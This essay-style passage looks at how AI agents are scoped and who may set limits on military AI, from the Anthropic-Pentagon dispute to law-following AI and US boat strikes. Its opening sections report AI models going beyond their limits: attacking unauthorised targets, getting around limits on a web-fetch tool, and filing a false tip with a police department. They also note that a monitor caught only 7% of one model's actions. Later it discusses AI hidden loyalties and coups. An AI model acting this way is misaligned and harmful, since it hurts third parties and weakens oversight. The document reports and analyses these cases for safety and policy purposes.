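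A second monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, in which the monitor had instructions to allow hacking. Authorised and unauthorised attacks can consist of the same commands, so a monitor also needs information about which targets are authorised.

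Under Anthropic's new rules for test partners, every prompt should list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Partners must also check that the network is sealed and that the task can be solved. The second check matters because at least three of the four attacks began after the model had failed to reach or break into its intended target.

The rules also require partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, so a prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. If the model discovers a connection, the instruction still applies, but a statement that it has no access would be false and wouldn't tell it what to do next.

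### Misuse of sites that anyone may visit

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes some milder cases. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four attacks.

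In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026) and left the name and contact fields empty.

A list of permitted addresses would not have prevented the false tip. Anyone may visit a police department's website, and its form is open to the public, but the department invites tips only from people who know something. An agent's scope therefore has to cover what it may do on each site as well as which sites it may visit. Permitted actions are harder to specify because few website owners list every use they would object to. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has avoided the problem for now by cutting off live web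 access in its internal evaluations.

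## Who may redraw the boundary: government, law or developer

An operator who writes the scope for an AI agent works within limits already set by law, government policy and the developer's terms of use. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over whether a developer's terms should limit a military at all. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models on condition that nobody used them for two purposes, but the department wanted to use them for anything the law allowed.

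### Two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon later relied on it inside Maven during the war with Iran. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its public ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". This prohibition was only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not technically enforce its terms.

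In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each prohibition. His objection to surveillance was partly to the law, which lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a picture of anybody's life, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that.

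He objected to using today's models to control fully autonomous weapons because the models were not reliable enough, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to help the Pentagon improve these systems, but it had not accepted. Better models could therefore remove this objection, but they would make the surveillance he feared more effective.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the military's general-purpose AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

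The Pentagon also objected on practical grounds. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that the two categories had large grey areas and that negotiating individual uses with a company was unworkable. The grey areas clearly exist. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Phalanx gun, which picks its own targets while sailors supervise, is fully autonomous, and the term "mass surveillance" sets no minimum number of people.

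Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time for an exception. A crew with a missile one minute away would not have time to call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say in operations.

Michael's other worry arose from the US operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, apparently this one. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use. But a customer with one supplier has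 reason to be nervous about such questions, and Fortune (2026) reports that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings.

### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. On 26 February he wrote that Anthropic could not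 "in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Talks continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

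### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". Two match Anthropic's, and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI reconciles this term with its red lines by arguing that the law already forbids the uses it objects to, and by keeping technical control of its models.

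The contract says that nobody will use the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause forbids little by itself, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any type of weapon. OpenAI relies more on running the models only in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared engineers. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. A drone would need that if the enemy jammed its radio link, but with a working link it could receive its targets from a data centre.

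The first version of the contract mostly cited existing laws on surveillance, and Amodei argued that those laws left a gap. On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. These terms are closer to Anthropic's than "all lawful purposes" suggests, although "deliberate" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. According to The Decoder, "all lawful purposes" also leaves a lot open to interpretation.

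OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stands today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. That protects against a new statute, but much less against government lawyers who reinterpret existing law.

OpenAI kept more power than Anthropic had in one respect, because it runs and updates the filters on its models, while Anthropic could not access its model after handing it over. The Pentagon seems to have objected mainly to a supplier refusing to sign the clause. If it had mainly feared a supplier interfering in the middle of an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more.

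### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The older one, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under that law. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had set out its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum and had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery. She concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, though she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

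On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one against Anthropic under the second law, which dates from 2018 and has a wider definition. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

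Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", she read the word as referring to deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include an open refusal in a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is hard to answer. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading any of them could be a supply chain risk, and the label would depend on whom the Secretary chose to name. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's reply that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". That is a good reason for judges to be cautious about wartime purchasing, but a definition that fits every supplier still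 cannot identify the dangerous ones.

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the petition, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026).

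On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the label under the 2018 law still appears to be in force.

### Elected leaders or engineers?

The argument for letting the government redraw the boundary is accountability. Voters can remove a president who picks the wrong enemy, and Congress can stop paying for the war, but nobody elected Amodei. People who like his two prohibitions might not like the next executive's. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private citizen decided whether a country at war could carry out an operation.

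Amodei conceded much of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He also accepted that it could choose another supplier. A supplier that refuses a use has no veto when the customer can turn to other good suppliers, but its refusal comes much closer to a veto when it has the only model cleared for classified work. The government could fix that without labelling anybody a security risk, by clearing more models, as it has since done.

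The main objection to the government's position is that a clause permitting all lawful uses permits, in practice, whatever the executive's own lawyers approve. In military matters those lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and courts rarely hear the question before force is used.

Developers can argue that they know better than any customer where their product fails. An aircraft manufacturer states the speed above which the aircraft may break up, and air forces don't regard that limit as a veto. In a January email, Amodei defended his limits on this basis, describing them as conclusions about Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic later disclosed that its models had attacked real companies after misjudging what they were allowed to attack, which supports his argument.

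This argument is much weaker for surveillance. Claude would probably be good at combining purchased records, and knowing how a model works gives an engineer no special authority on how much privacy citizens should have. Developers' accountability for what their systems do is also doubtful. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims over design defects when the government had approved the design. A developer might lose its reputation over a wrongful strike, but the victims' families could find it very hard to sue.

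### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

A third proposal would let the law decide, rather than the government or the developer. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". They are most concerned about agents that do government work.

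Soldiers and officials already have a duty to refuse some orders. A US soldier, for example, must refuse a clearly illegal one, and a leader who plans a crime has to find enough people willing to carry it out. If obedient software replaces those people, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. A rule that binds the system no matter who gives the order would restore some of that protection, without depending on the opinions of one company's chief executive.

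*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, applies the same reasoning to the worst case, a coup. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers to follow them. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. The report identifies three main dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and a small group with sole access to AI much stronger than any other. Its remedies include training systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties and dividing control of military systems among several people.

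Amodei's first prohibition belongs partly to this concern, because a government that can watch everybody can find its opponents before they organise.

There is reason to act early, since a refusal will be harder to add once the systems are in service. This answers the objection that the danger is some way off because armies still depend on people. A more serious objection is that both sides in a coup usually claim to be the lawful government. A system that refuses to help overthrow the constitution has to decide which side is overthrowing it, perhaps within hours and from information that one side controls. Whoever trained the system will have influenced that decision, and the report names leaders of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup.

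Law-following AI has a similar difficulty in less dramatic cases. It works best where everyone agrees on what the law forbids, but governments sometimes reinterpret the law to allow what they want to do.

### From drug smugglers to combatants

For decades the US Coast Guard stopped suspected drug boats at sea and arrested the crews. In February 2025 the State Department listed several Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. This listing lets the government freeze the groups' money and prosecute their supporters, but does not authorise it to kill anyone. On 2 September US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. By the end of the year similar strikes had killed more than 100.

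About a month after the first strike, the administration told Congress that the country was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels and that the smugglers were "unlawful combatants". On this theory, the cartels are organised and armed, and their drugs kill so many Americans that trafficking amounts to an armed attack. A secret Justice Department opinion reportedly added that drug money pays for violence against American allies, which would make the cargo a military target. The United States has attacked an enemy's income before, in 2015, when its aircraft destroyed hundreds of tanker trucks that carried oil for Islamic State.

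Critics reply that selling drugs is a crime rather than an armed attack, even when many buyers die. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires an organised armed group and sustained fighting, and the boats were not attacking anyone. Without such a conflict, the crews were criminal suspects, and killing a suspect who poses no imminent threat to life is murder. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated international human rights law.

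Even if there were an armed conflict, the theory would have trouble justifying attacks on the people on board. Under the ICRC's guidance, a smuggler whose cargo only raises money would normally still be a protected civilian. In 2015 American aircraft dropped leaflets to warn the truck drivers before attacking their trucks. The critics seem to have the better argument, mainly because treating overdose deaths as an "armed attack" would turn many other harmful trades into wars.

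The wider category also lowered the standard of identification. After a briefing in October 2025, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said officials had told members of Congress that a strike did not require positively identifying the people on a boat, only linking the boat to a listed group. That month two men survived a strike, and the United States sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

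Two men survived the first missile on 2 September, and US forces fired again and killed them. The White House said the admiral in command had acted lawfully, and officials argued that the wreck and its cargo were still a legitimate target. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

In December 2025 a user gave a similar case to the chatbot on GenAI.mil, which had just launched with Google's Gemini. In this hypothetical, a commander destroys a suspected drug boat and then orders a second missile fired at two survivors clinging to the wreckage. According to press accounts, including Futurism's, the chatbot answered that the order to kill the survivors would be plainly illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it.

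### Whose reading of the law?

The chatbot's question was easy because the manual covers it almost word for word. The chatbot also relied on the user's account of the facts. An officer who wanted a different answer could describe the same two men as combatants trying to save their cargo and radio for help. One reply to one prompt is little evidence of how the chatbot would respond to that description.

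The first missile is a harder case for a system told to follow "the law". If the system accepts the government's official reading of the law, it will approve the strike, and the instruction to follow the law adds nothing to an ordinary order. If it relies on its own reading, its developer has in effect decided a question of war by choosing the training data, and every copy of the model will apply the same answer at once. In that case, Hegseth's complaint about a veto would have some merit.

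A better rule would depend on how clear the law is and how much harm a mistake would do. Where the text of the law covers the case, as it does with the shipwrecked, the system should refuse the order, no matter who gives it. Where officials and independent lawyers disagree, the system could decline to select or attack anyone by itself, pass the decision to a named person and record the legal opinion that person relies on. A government could still carry out a disputed strike, but a person would have to order it and answer for it later.

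Almost anything becomes disputed once somebody publishes an opinion against it, so an enemy's lawyers could use the rule to try to paralyse an army. The rule would need a narrower test, such as whether a court has ruled on the question or whether the government's theory departs from its own published manual. The boat strikes would meet the second, because the manual follows the usual requirements for an armed conflict and the government's theory does not.

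Delay would also do little harm in that case, because a drone can follow a smuggling boat for hours while lawyers argue, and the Coast Guard can still stop the boat before it reaches land. There is no time to wait when a missile is heading for a ship, but hardly any lawyer disputes the right to shoot it down.
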